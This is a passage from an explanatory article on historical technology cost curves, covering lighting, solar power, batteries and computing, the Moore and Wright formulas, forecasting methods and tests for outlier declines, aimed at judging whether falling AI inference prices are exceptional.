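# Historical Technology Cost Curves: Which Are Outliers, and Whether AI Inference Is One

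## How a fall in cost is measured

A technology cost curve is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology's output, plotted against time or against cumulative production, which is the total number of units that producers have ever made. Engineers and economists have drawn such curves for aeroplanes, memory chips, solar panels, beer and several dozen industrial chemicals. Most of the published curves slope downwards, but at very different speeds: some technologies take decades to halve in cost, others less than two years. (Textbook microeconomics uses "cost curve" for something else, the relation between a firm's costs and the quantity it makes at one moment.)

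The steepest fall in cost may now be in artificial intelligence. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of obtaining a given level of performance from an AI system had been falling 13-fold a year. They compared this with electricity, computing, lithium batteries and DNA sequencing and found that none had become cheaper as quickly. Judging such a claim requires defining the unit and its price, and stating rates so that a record of seven centuries can be compared with one of three years.

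### Units, prices and the history of light

Cost curves show real costs, which are adjusted for general inflation. If a lamp sells for $100 in two successive years while prices in general rise 10%, its real price has fallen about 9%. The figures are usually the prices buyers pay rather than what producers spend, because firms publish only their prices. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) would have preferred unit costs for the 51 products they studied but mostly had to use prices. Using prices biases the results whenever prices and costs change at different rates, for example when a firm sells below cost to drive out a rival and raises its price later.

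Choosing the unit is difficult because a technology can improve in more than one way. A car can become faster or cheaper, and no single number captures both. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because that measure applies to almost anything. The paper acknowledges that the unit itself may change. For example, a transistor in a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate transistors that engineers once soldered by hand.

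Artificial light is the classic example of measuring cost with a unit that stays the same over time. In the 1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire and measured its light with a light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman lamp burning sesame oil. As Tim Harford recounts in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus wanted to isolate illumination, which people have always paid for, from the device that supplied it. The unit is the lumen-hour, which is one lumen sustained for an hour. A lumen measures the visible light a source gives off, and a candle gives off about 13. Gathering and chopping wood for 60 hours yields about 1,000 lumen-hours, as much light as a modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes.

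Harford tracks how much light that 60-hour week of work would buy as lamps improved. In 1900 it bought ten days of continuous light from a Thomas Edison carbon-filament bulb, in 1920 more than five months from a tungsten bulb, in 1990 ten years, and a couple of years later, with compact fluorescent bulbs, 52 years. The increase from 54 minutes to 52 years is a factor of about 500,000. This measures the fall in price in hours of work, which is faster than the fall in the inflation-adjusted price because an hour of work now earns much more.

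The money price of light has also fallen a long way, and British records show why. The historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson traced lighting in the United Kingdom from 1300 to 2000, and Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* splits their result into two parts. Fuel and electricity became about 10 times cheaper, and lamps became nearly 1,400 times better at turning energy into light. The price of light is the price of energy divided by the efficiency of the lamp, so the two gains multiply, and light became nearly 12,000 times cheaper. (The rounded figures multiply to 14,000.) Tracking only the price of energy would miss almost all of this fall.

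An input can become more expensive while the service gets cheaper. Electricity at first cost British households five times as much as gas for the same amount of energy, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light cost half as much as gas light.

Official price statistics handle such switches badly because they track the prices of goods, not of what the goods do. Harford gives the example of a journey from Lisbon to Luanda. A statistician can track the steamship fare for years, but once airlines open the route and travellers willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to record that the cost of the journey has doubled. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the early nineteenth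 century. Light is unusually well suited to being priced by what it does, but even the lumen-hour leaves out that a wood fire also cooks food and keeps its owner warm, and that steady light is worth more than flickering light.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two formulas describe most cost curves. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, a history that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) retells. Researchers later generalised the observation to any technology that improves exponentially with time. Applied to cost, Moore's law in this general form is

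C(t) = B × e^(−mt)

where C(t) is the real cost of a unit in year t, B is the cost at the start, and m is the log rate of decline, the amount by which the natural logarithm of the cost falls each year. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis the curve is a straight line. Nothing in the formula except the calendar moves the cost.

Theodore Wright had proposed a different driver in 1936, from a study of aircraft manufacture. He found that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell with the number already built:

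C = C0 × Q^(−w)

Here C0 is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative production, and w, the Wright exponent, determines how strongly cost responds to experience. Wright attributed the fall in cost to workers growing familiar with the job and getting better tools. He also found that spending on materials responded far less than spending on labour, as *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes. Wright studied fixed designs, whereas Moore followed a succession of newly designed chips, a difference that *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses. Later writers have applied Wright's formula well beyond his evidence, to whole industries in which the product keeps changing.

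The exponent w is easier to grasp as a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), whatever the initial Q, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w), as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.38, which means each doubling reduces the cost to about 77% of its previous level, a learning rate of about 23%.

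How fast a technology's price falls depends on how quickly its cumulative production doubles as well as on its learning rate. The same team estimates a Wright exponent of 0.91 for geothermal electricity and 0.68 for DRAM, the working memory of computers, which convert to learning rates of about 47% and 38%. But cumulative production of geothermal electricity took about 13 years to double, while that of DRAM took only a little over one. As a result, DRAM became about 36% cheaper each year and geothermal electricity about 5%.

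### When the two laws coincide

Moore's formula contains time and no production, Wright's contains production and no time, and yet both fit the same records. The engineer Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially at a log rate g, so that

Q(t) = A × e^(gt)

with A its starting value. Put this into Wright's formula:

C(t) = C0 × (A × e^(gt))^(−w) = C0 × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

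The terms in front of the last factor are constants, so this is Moore's law, with m = w × g. Rearranging gives w = m / g, so the Wright exponent equals the log rate of cost decline divided by the log rate of growth in cumulative production. The cost of solar modules fell at a log rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, and 0.121 / 0.318 is 0.38, the same exponent that Lafond and colleagues obtained by fitting Wright's formula directly. The match is much looser for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Their ratio is 0.11, and their fitted exponent is 0.07.

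Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on 62 technologies in the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost and production records at the Santa Fe Institute, and found that the calculated exponents were close to the fitted ones. This is partly a statistical effect, because cumulative production is a running total that smooths out fluctuations in annual output. Lafond and colleagues showed that the smoothed series is hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth, and when production grows that way, cost records cannot be used to distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law.

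The two formulas give different results when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar module production doubled from 0.318 to 0.636, the cost would keep falling by about 11% a year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law it would fall by about 21% a year, because the log rate of decline would also double. If annual output stopped growing, the cost would fall more and more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues could not tell from their data which formula is right in such cases, because too few of the technologies had departed from exponential growth in production.

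Whether producing more makes a technology cheaper matters for policy. If it does, a government can speed up the decline in cost by buying early and in bulk. If the decline comes from time or outside research, subsidizing early purchases buys expensive units but does little to lower later costs. A close fit to Wright's formula is not enough to tell which is true, because causation may also run the other way. When demand is sensitive to price, a fall in price raises sales, and the chart of cost against cumulative production looks much the same.

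### Converting one rate into another

Writers on cost curves quote the same speed in several ways, and most of the confusion in comparisons comes from mixing them. The most direct is the annual factor, F, which is how many times cheaper a unit is after one year. The others follow from it:

- yearly percentage fall = 1 − 1/F
- quarterly percentage fall = 1 − F^(−1/4)
- log rate = ln F
- halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F, or about 8.3 divided by the log rate

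The 13-fold annual fall in the cost of AI is equivalent to a 1.90-fold fall each quarter, since 1.90 is the fourth root of 13. After one quarter the price is 1/1.90 of what it was, or 53%, which is a fall of 47%. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, and dividing 8.3 by 2.56 gives a halving time of about 3.2 months. By comparison, a technology whose price falls 40% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, has an annual factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, a log rate of 0.51 and a halving time of about 16 months.

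| Decline | Annual factor | Yearly fall | Quarterly fall | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed level of performance (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 92% | 47% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| A price falling 40% a year | 1.67 | 40% | 12% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| Solar modules (Lafond and colleagues) | 1.13 | 11% | 3% | 0.12 | 5.7 years |
| UK lighting, 1800–2000 | 1.04 | 4% | 1% | 0.04 | 17 years |

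The last row uses Fouquet and Pearson's finding, in *Seven centuries of energy services*, that light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had cost in 1800. Over two hundred years, a 3,000-fold fall takes a decline of only about 4% a year. Nordhaus, in a passage quoted by AIER, an American economics institute, put the gain in the efficiency of lamps between 1800 and 1992 at a factor of 900, which is a similar rate of 3.5% a year.

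Percentages are misleading when costs fall quickly. Yearly falls of 92% and 96% look similar, but the first is a factor of 12.5 and the second a factor of 25. Averaging percentages or factors across years also gives the wrong result. A product that becomes four times cheaper in one year and stays at the same price the next has become, on average, twice as cheap each year. Averaging the log rates, 1.39 and 0, gives 0.69, which is ln 2 and so corresponds to a factor of 2. Averaging the factors, 4 and 1, gives 2.5.

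Log rates also make sense of claims that one cost is falling many times "faster" than another. Roodman and Bye describe the cost of AI as falling 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. Dividing AI's log rate by 18 gives 0.14 for batteries, a believable fall of about 13% a year. They cannot mean the ratio of annual factors, because dividing AI's factor of 13 by 18 gives less than one, which would mean batteries were getting more expensive.

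### The terms used for AI prices

The AI models considered here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets once, in training. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and customers pay for it each time they ask a question. Companies usually bill it by the token, a short piece of text that may be a word or part of one. The investment firm Bond cites a rule of thumb from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 100 tokens are about 75 words.

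A token resembles a unit of fuel more than a unit of light. Two models may charge the same per token and use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem, or use the same number and get different answers. Analysts therefore turn to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that produce a score. One that Roodman and Bye use, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. The cost at a fixed score is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen score on a chosen benchmark, and it is this quantity that they found falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), working from a different collection of benchmark prices, put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. (Economists also construct price indices for AI, which combine the prices of many products.)

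The frontier means the most capable models available at a given date. Because it moves, the price of using a frontier model can rise while the price of a fixed score falls. Models also differ in who may run them. The developer of a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, keeps the parameters and decides who gets access and on what terms. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The blogger jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, gives GLM-5.3-flash as an example and notes that people either pay a company to host such models or run them on their own hardware. People who use their own hardware pay for chips and electricity, and no developer sets a price per token.

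## What an ordinary cost curve looks like

Most products become cheaper slowly, and that is the baseline for judging whether a 13-fold yearly fall is extraordinary. In the standard collection of cost records, the median technology became about 6% cheaper each year, which halves its cost in about 12 years. A few technologies, mostly in computing, became cheaper much faster, and about a fifth did not become measurably cheaper.

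### The Performance Curve Database

Those records come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and his collaborators built it by searching research articles, government reports and market studies for technologies with yearly figures on both production and cost (or price). For their 2013 test, they kept every series that ran for at least ten years without a gap and in which the unit served the same function throughout. This left 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years.

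They tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas to see which forecasts costs best. Goddard's law (1982) makes cost depend on annual production, so all savings come from economies of scale. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined Goddard's formula with Wright's, and Nordhaus combined Wright's with Moore's. The fourth was Wright's law with a one-year delay.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They took a year in a technology's record, fitted each formula to the data before it, and compared the formula's forecasts for later years with the real costs. They repeated this for other starting years and for every technology. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast cost and the real cost, so a forecast of twice the real cost counts as much as a forecast of half.

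Nordhaus's combined formula showed why such a test is necessary. It fitted the past well but made large, erratic errors on years outside the data used to fit it, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Of the remaining five formulas, Wright's law made the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap grew slightly at long horizons. Similar results were to be expected because production had grown steadily in most of the records. Goddard's law did worse than the others over short horizons, which suggests that experience lowers costs beyond what scale alone achieves. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the best test would come from technologies whose annual output fell, and the database contains few of them.

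Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Errors also grew with the number of years between the forecast and its target date. The square root of the error rose in a straight line, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew by more each year. For example, from data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

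### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to each record and extended it, even when the latest cost lay well off the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and the drift μ is its average yearly change. A negative drift means the technology is getting cheaper, and the size of the drift is the log rate of decline. The last term, n(t), is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price of solar panels, the next forecast starts from the higher price, whereas under a trend line the price would return to its old path.

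To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond added τ times the average past change to the latest value. If they estimated that average from m yearly changes, and the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast. The second is there because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the drift, and the error is added again in every year of the forecast. With five yearly changes and a 20-year horizon, the two terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift.

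Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. The real errors were larger than predicted, because a year in which costs fall unusually fast or slowly tends to be followed by another like it. Once they included this correlation, the predicted errors matched the real ones at all horizons. Beyond about 11 years, the hindcasts showed some sign that costs had fallen slightly less than forecast.

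Solar modules are a test of the method, since a decade has passed. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and Farmer and Lafond estimated that its cost would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Ten years at that rate leads to about $0.30. The typical module in 2023 cost $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

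Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Across the improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (log rate of decline)

which accounts for 87% of the variation in K. A technology with a log rate of 0.06 would have a K of about 0.07, so its cost would rise in nearly one year in five even though its long-run trend is downwards. At a log rate of 0.5, K would be 0.40. Three years of data on such a technology would give a drift estimate with a standard error of about 0.23, nearly half of the rate itself. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance. They suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

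### How the rates are distributed

Farmer and Lafond's version of the database has 66 series, because they needed only cost data and could include technologies without production figures. In 53 of the series, costs fell by more than chance would explain, at a 10% significance level.

| Category | Series | Fastest decline (log rate) | Series with no significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 1 | 0.84 (DNA sequencing) | 0 |
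| Computer hardware | 4 | 0.58 (hard disk drives) | 0 |
| Chemicals | 43 | 0.12 (polyester fibre) | 4 |
| Energy | 10 | 0.10 (solar modules) | 6 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 0.08 (cars) | 1 |
| Food | 4 | 0.03 (beer) | 2 |

The median log rate of cost decline is 0.06 a year for all 66 technologies and 0.07 for the 53 improving ones. The costs of DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes all fell at log rates of 0.36 or more, and no other technology exceeded 0.12. Polyester fibre, the fastest of the rest, became about 11% cheaper a year. Solar modules, a famous example of falling costs, became cheaper only slightly faster than several common plastics over the period these records cover.

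The 13 technologies without a significant fall in cost include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, magnesium and gas pipelines. Some, such as Brazilian ethanol, became cheaper on average, but too erratically to rule out chance.

Nuclear electricity had the largest increase, at a log rate of 0.13, or about 14% a year. This figure comes from only 20 noisy yearly observations and cannot hold for the industry's whole history, because two decades at that rate would multiply the cost by more than ten. Farmer and Lafond describe a two- or threefold increase over the longer period. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Part of the increase paid for safer plants, so a kilowatt-hour at the end of the record is not quite the same product as one at the beginning.

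### Solar panels, batteries and electricity

After adjusting for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three since then without any trend. Oil and gas are similar. Companies have become much better at finding and extracting these fuels, but they use up the most accessible deposits first, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, estimated learning rates for the main ways of generating and storing electricity. For generation, they used levelised cost, which is a plant's total lifetime cost, including finance, divided by the electricity it produces.

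| Technology | Cost in 2020 | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries for the grid | $310 per kWh of capacity | 25% |
| Solar electricity | $57 per MWh | 20% |
| Wind electricity | $41 per MWh | 13% |
| Electricity from biomass | $72 per MWh | 3% |
| Hydropower | $47 per MWh | 0% |
| Nuclear electricity | $90 per MWh | 0% |

Way and colleagues gave no learning rate to electricity from coal ($60 per MWh) or gas ($50). For part of the twentieth century, power stations became cheaper and more efficient, which made electricity cheaper. But fuel then became a larger share of the total cost, and fuel prices have no downward trend. Farmer and Lafond calculated that coal had little room left to improve, because a typical plant turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and even doubling that would only halve the fuel bill. The cost of solar modules halves about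 every seven and a half years.

Batteries have the highest learning rate in the table, but their cost fell about as fast as that of solar and wind, around 10% a year for several decades. The most recent figures for solar and wind are Baumgärtner and Farmer's, based on about 20,000 national data points. Since 1990 the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 12% a year, as has the cost of everything else in a solar farm (frames, wiring, labour and permits), which the industry calls the balance of system. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper a year, but the cost of installing them did not fall.

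If these trends continued to 2050, solar electricity would cost about $8 per MWh and wind about $43. The solar figure is based on Moore's law. Wright's law gives a higher figure, $12 to $15, because solar capacity cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also question the common belief that China made solar power cheap. They estimate that solar electricity has become about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957, and that it was already 1,000 times cheaper by 2005, before Chinese manufacturers entered the world market in force. They credit China with about half of the tenfold fall since then, and divide 5 by 10,000 to get a share of 0.05%. This is misleading because successive falls multiply. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall is about 17% of a 10,000-fold one, so China's contribution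 is much larger than they calculate, though still the smaller part.

For a long time most energy modellers assumed that solar power would improve at roughly the ordinary rate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine teams, of how fast the cost of building solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. The modellers had decades of data on solar power, and extrapolating from it would have worked better than a cautious guess. Many of their models also set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

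Forecasts that follow each technology's own record have done better. Lafond and colleagues extended the random-walk method to Wright's law, so that a forecast depends on future production and includes a range of likely errors. Across 51 technologies, it was only slightly more accurate than the version based on Moore's law. Way and colleagues used the same method for their energy forecasts. By then, researchers had tested it in roughly 6,000 hindcasts, and its errors were close to the predicted size up to 20 years ahead.

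### Why some technologies learn faster than others

Costs fall at different speeds partly because production grows at different rates. American military production in the Second World War is unusually good evidence that production itself affects costs, because the government ordered tanks and aircraft out of need, not because they had become cheaper. Output rose sharply, then collapsed when the war ended. According to Way and colleagues' summary of a study by Lafond and other researchers, roughly half of the decline in the cost of this equipment followed production of the particular item, and the other half followed a general trend over time.

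Learning rates differ too, and design complexity is one explanation. *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney et al., 2011) models a technology as a set of components that have to fit together, so that changing one means changing several others. Suppose that d components must change at once. Engineers try new versions of all d at random and keep them only if their combined cost is lower than the present cost, c.

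As c falls, success becomes rarer. The chance that d random costs add up to less than c is proportional to c^d when c is small. A successful attempt lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c. The expected gain per attempt is therefore proportional to c × c^d, and after N attempts the cost declines as

c ∝ N^(−1/d)

If the number of attempts grows in line with cumulative production, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of 1/d, where d is the number of components that must change together. The learning rate is 50% when engineers can change a component on its own (d = 1), 21% when three must change together, and 7% when ten must. In real designs, some parts have more connections than others, and those parts can become bottlenecks for the whole technology.

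Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) adds a second factor, how much producers must adapt a technology to each place or customer. A factory can make millions of identical solar modules and apply what it learns from one batch to the next. A nuclear plant has many interacting parts, and its builders must also adapt it to the site and the country's safety rules. Much of what they learn on one project therefore does not carry over to the next.

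Solar and wind power support this account. Solar panels have stayed about the same size while installation has become simpler and more standardised, so both the panels and their installation have become cheaper. Wind turbines became cheaper largely by getting bigger, and Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which would cancel any savings from installers' experience.

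When one part of a technology stays at the same cost while others get cheaper, the total cost falls more slowly over time. Suppose that turbines and installation each make up half the cost of a wind farm, which is roughly true today, and that only turbines get cheaper, by 4% a year. The total cost falls by 2% in the first year. After 20 years, turbines are about 31% of the total, which then falls by 1.2% a year. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the same effect in electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. A technology's overall learning rate can therefore decline even if the learning rate of each part is constant.

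These theories explain the direction of the differences better than their size. *Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled energy model for Europe* (2022) gives 5% to 25% as the usual range of learning rates, with small modular technologies tending towards the top and large plants towards the bottom. Yet Way and colleagues note that modularity accounts for only a small fraction of the variance between technologies. Nobody can yet calculate from a new product's design how quickly it will become cheaper, so forecasters still rely on its past record.

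### What the records leave out

Way and colleagues state that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, but four fifths of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data became cheaper. Both can be true if the database over-represents technologies that improve, which is likely given how Nagy's team built it.

Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their series, which come from published experience curves, are not a representative sample. Researchers seldom publish a curve for a product whose cost never changed. The requirement of ten unbroken years of data also excludes products that failed early. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories, has been in commercial use for 50 years without becoming cheaper, but it is missing from the 66 series. Chemicals are heavily over-represented, and many of their records come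 from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, before the oil shocks.

Technologies missing from the database could substantially lower the median log rate of cost decline. Dropping the 13 recorded technologies without a significant fall only raises the median from 0.06 to 0.07. But if there were one unrecorded technology with a flat cost for every two recorded ones, the median would be between 0.02 and 0.03. With one for every recorded technology, it would be about zero. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the growth of forecast errors kept its shape. This shows that no small group of series drives their result, but it doesn't test the effect of technologies that were never in the sample.

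Unmeasured improvements in quality bias the data in the opposite direction. The database records the price of a television set but not what the set can do, so it understates how much cheaper a picture of a given quality became. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for this but found it would take too much work, and discarding every doubtful series would have left them with little data.

Fast declines are probably the least likely to be missing from the records, because a technology that halves in cost every year or two attracts attention. If so, 5 in 66 overstates how common they are among technologies in general. But the sample contains no software or online services, so it gives no direct evidence of how common fast declines are there.

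## What makes a cost curve an outlier

People call a fall in cost extraordinary when the price falls fast for decades, drops suddenly after years of little change, or falls a long way with each doubling of cumulative production. A technology can be unusual in one of these ways and ordinary in the others, so each needs its own test.

### Tests for speed, breaks and learning

The speed test uses the average log rate over a record of T years,

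r = (ln p(0) − ln p(T)) / T

where p(0) is the first real price and p(T) the last. In the Santa Fe records, any cut-off between log rates of 0.12 and 0.36 separates the same five fast technologies from the rest. A cut-off of 0.25, or 22% a year, is near the middle of that gap. Because prices are noisy, the measured rate should clear it by two standard errors:

r − 2K/√T > 0.25

As in the random-walk model, K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log price. Transistors, DRAM, hard disks and DNA sequencing pass the test, while laser diodes narrowly fail. Their log rate was 0.36, but the record has only 12 yearly changes, which leaves a margin of error of 0.17.

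The break test compares a new price with a forecast from earlier ones. Suppose a price fell at an average log rate r for m years, and its logarithm then fell by a total of f over the next τ years. The break statistic is

z = (f − rτ) / (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

The ratio z divides the part of the fall that the old trend would not have produced by the typical forecast error. Farmer and Lafond showed that under their model z follows the same bell-shaped distribution (Student's t, with m − 1 degrees of freedom) for every technology and every forecast horizon. With 20 years of earlier data, z would exceed 2.1 by chance in about one forecast in 40. Because fast years tend to cluster, the squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the formula predicts, and a cut-off of 3 roughly allows for this.

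Because K is in the denominator, the same price drop can be a break for one technology and nearly ordinary for another. A 90% drop in two years would give a z of about 2.5 for DRAM and about 30 for beer.

The learning test divides the log rate of cost decline by g, the log rate at which cumulative production grows, and converts the result to a learning rate:

1 − 2^(−r/g) > 50%

The design-complexity model allows a learning rate of at most 50%. Of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, seven exceed it: cars, milk and five industrial chemicals. None is a computing product, and cumulative production of each grew by 6% a year or less. Milk has an apparent learning rate of 83%, but it improved by only 2% a year because its cumulative production would take about a century to double. (The data for cars and milk measure performance, not cost.) By contrast, laser diodes became cheaper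 faster than all but three of the 51 products, but their learning rate was only 17%, lower than that of 43 others.

Learning rates also depend on production before the records began, which is usually unknown. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by assuming that output had always grown at the rate in the data, so that earlier cumulative production equals the first year's output divided by its growth rate. Suppose that a factory's output grows 1% a year and its unit cost falls 2% a year for 20 years. Under this assumption, the factory had already made 100 times its first recorded year's output, so cumulative production grows only 22% over the record and the learning rate is about 75%. Counting only from the first recorded year, cumulative production grows about 23-fold and the learning rate is about 8%. The estimated learning rate of a slow-growing product therefore depends heavily on what is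 assumed about earlier production.

### Four invented products

The following products are invented, and their K values follow the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted between speed and noise.

- The price of a chip falls 40% a year for 30 years, while cumulative production doubles every year.
- The price of a drug falls 5% a year for 20 years and then drops 90% in two years. Cumulative production grows 10% a year throughout.
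- The price of a sensor halves every year for eight years, while cumulative production grows tenfold a year.
- A display has the same price trend and growth in production as the chip, but only its first three years are on record.

| Product | Log rate | Break statistic | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.51 (outlier) | small in nearly every year | 40% |
| Drug | 0.15 | 25 (outlier) | 67% (outlier) |
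| Sensor | 0.69 (outlier) | small in nearly every year | 19% |
| Display | 0.51, give or take 0.47 | too few years to test | 4% to 63% |

The chip passes only the speed test. Anyone who had followed its price would have expected each new fall, however large.

The drug fails the speed test because 20 slow years dilute the two fast ones, but its break is clear. It passes the learning test, but that result is misleading. Its learning rate was 31% before the drop and would be more than 99.9% if measured over the last two years alone, so the overall figure of 67% describes neither period.

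The sensor has the fastest price decline and the lowest learning rate among the three products with enough data. Growing tenfold a year takes 3.3 doublings, so halving in price each year works out to a drop of about 19% per doubling. Nothing can grow tenfold a year for long. If growth slowed to one doubling a year and Wright's law held, the sensor's price would fall only about 19% a year, and it would no longer pass the speed test.

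The display may be as remarkable as the chip, but three years of data are too few to establish that, because its price could be falling by anything from 4% to 63% a year. That range assumes that K is known. If K must also be estimated from the same three years, the margin widens from two standard errors to 4.3, and the data are consistent with a price that is rising in the long run.

### Why short records produce extreme rates

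If yearly changes are independent, their average over T years has a standard error of K/√T, where K is their standard deviation. An average over three years is therefore about three times as uncertain as one over 30 years. With the correlation that best matched Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the standard error over a long record is about 1.4 times K/√T.

The average yearly rate of price change depends only on the first and last prices, so adding observations between them does not improve the estimate. The intermediate prices cancel when the yearly changes in log price are added together. One unusual price at either end can therefore change the rate considerably. When Lafond and colleagues left out one yearly observation for laser diodes because production data were missing, the log rate fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

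Choosing a period because it looks dramatic makes matters worse. Solar modules have a long-run log rate of about 0.10 and a K of 0.15, so a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.09. If 30 years of such data are divided into ten three-year periods, the fastest will on average show a log rate of about 0.23, more than twice the true rate. If 66 technologies all had this same trend and noise, the fastest of their 660 periods would, by chance alone, show a log rate of about 0.37, or 31% a year, and would look like a computing technology.

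A fair comparison fixes the period before looking at the prices, or compares the fastest three years of one technology with the fastest three years of the others. It is usually better to use the whole record when a long one exists. When Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on 16 yearly changes instead of 4, errors fell by roughly the amount expected if each technology's rate of cost change were stable.

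### How the first price changes the rate

New products often start out extremely expensive because engineers make them by hand for a customer with no alternative. One of the first uses of solar cells was to power the satellite Vanguard I in 1958. Solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 a watt in 2013. After inflation, the price fell about 2,330-fold over 57 years, or 13% a year. It fell by about 10% a year from 1980 onwards, which implies about 17% a year before then. A comparison between solar power and a technology whose records begin with mass production should use the rate since 1980.

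The effect is largest in short records. Suppose a prototype costs $1,000, the first commercial version costs $100 a year later, and the price then falls 10% a year. Ten years after the prototype, the average fall is 28% a year, fast enough to exceed the cut-off of 0.25 before any allowance for noise. After 30 years, it is 16%. Measured from the commercial version, the average is 10% in both cases.

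Excluding early prices is not always right, since the fall from $1,000 to $100 was real and may have made the product useful. But it happened only once, and averaging it into a yearly rate suggests that similar falls will continue.

### How often trends break

Sudden breaks are the subject of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. The group wanted to know whether progress in artificial intelligence was likely to jump, and looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

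size = (gain since the last data point / earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

If a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it gained 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate at 10 to 100 years and large above 100.

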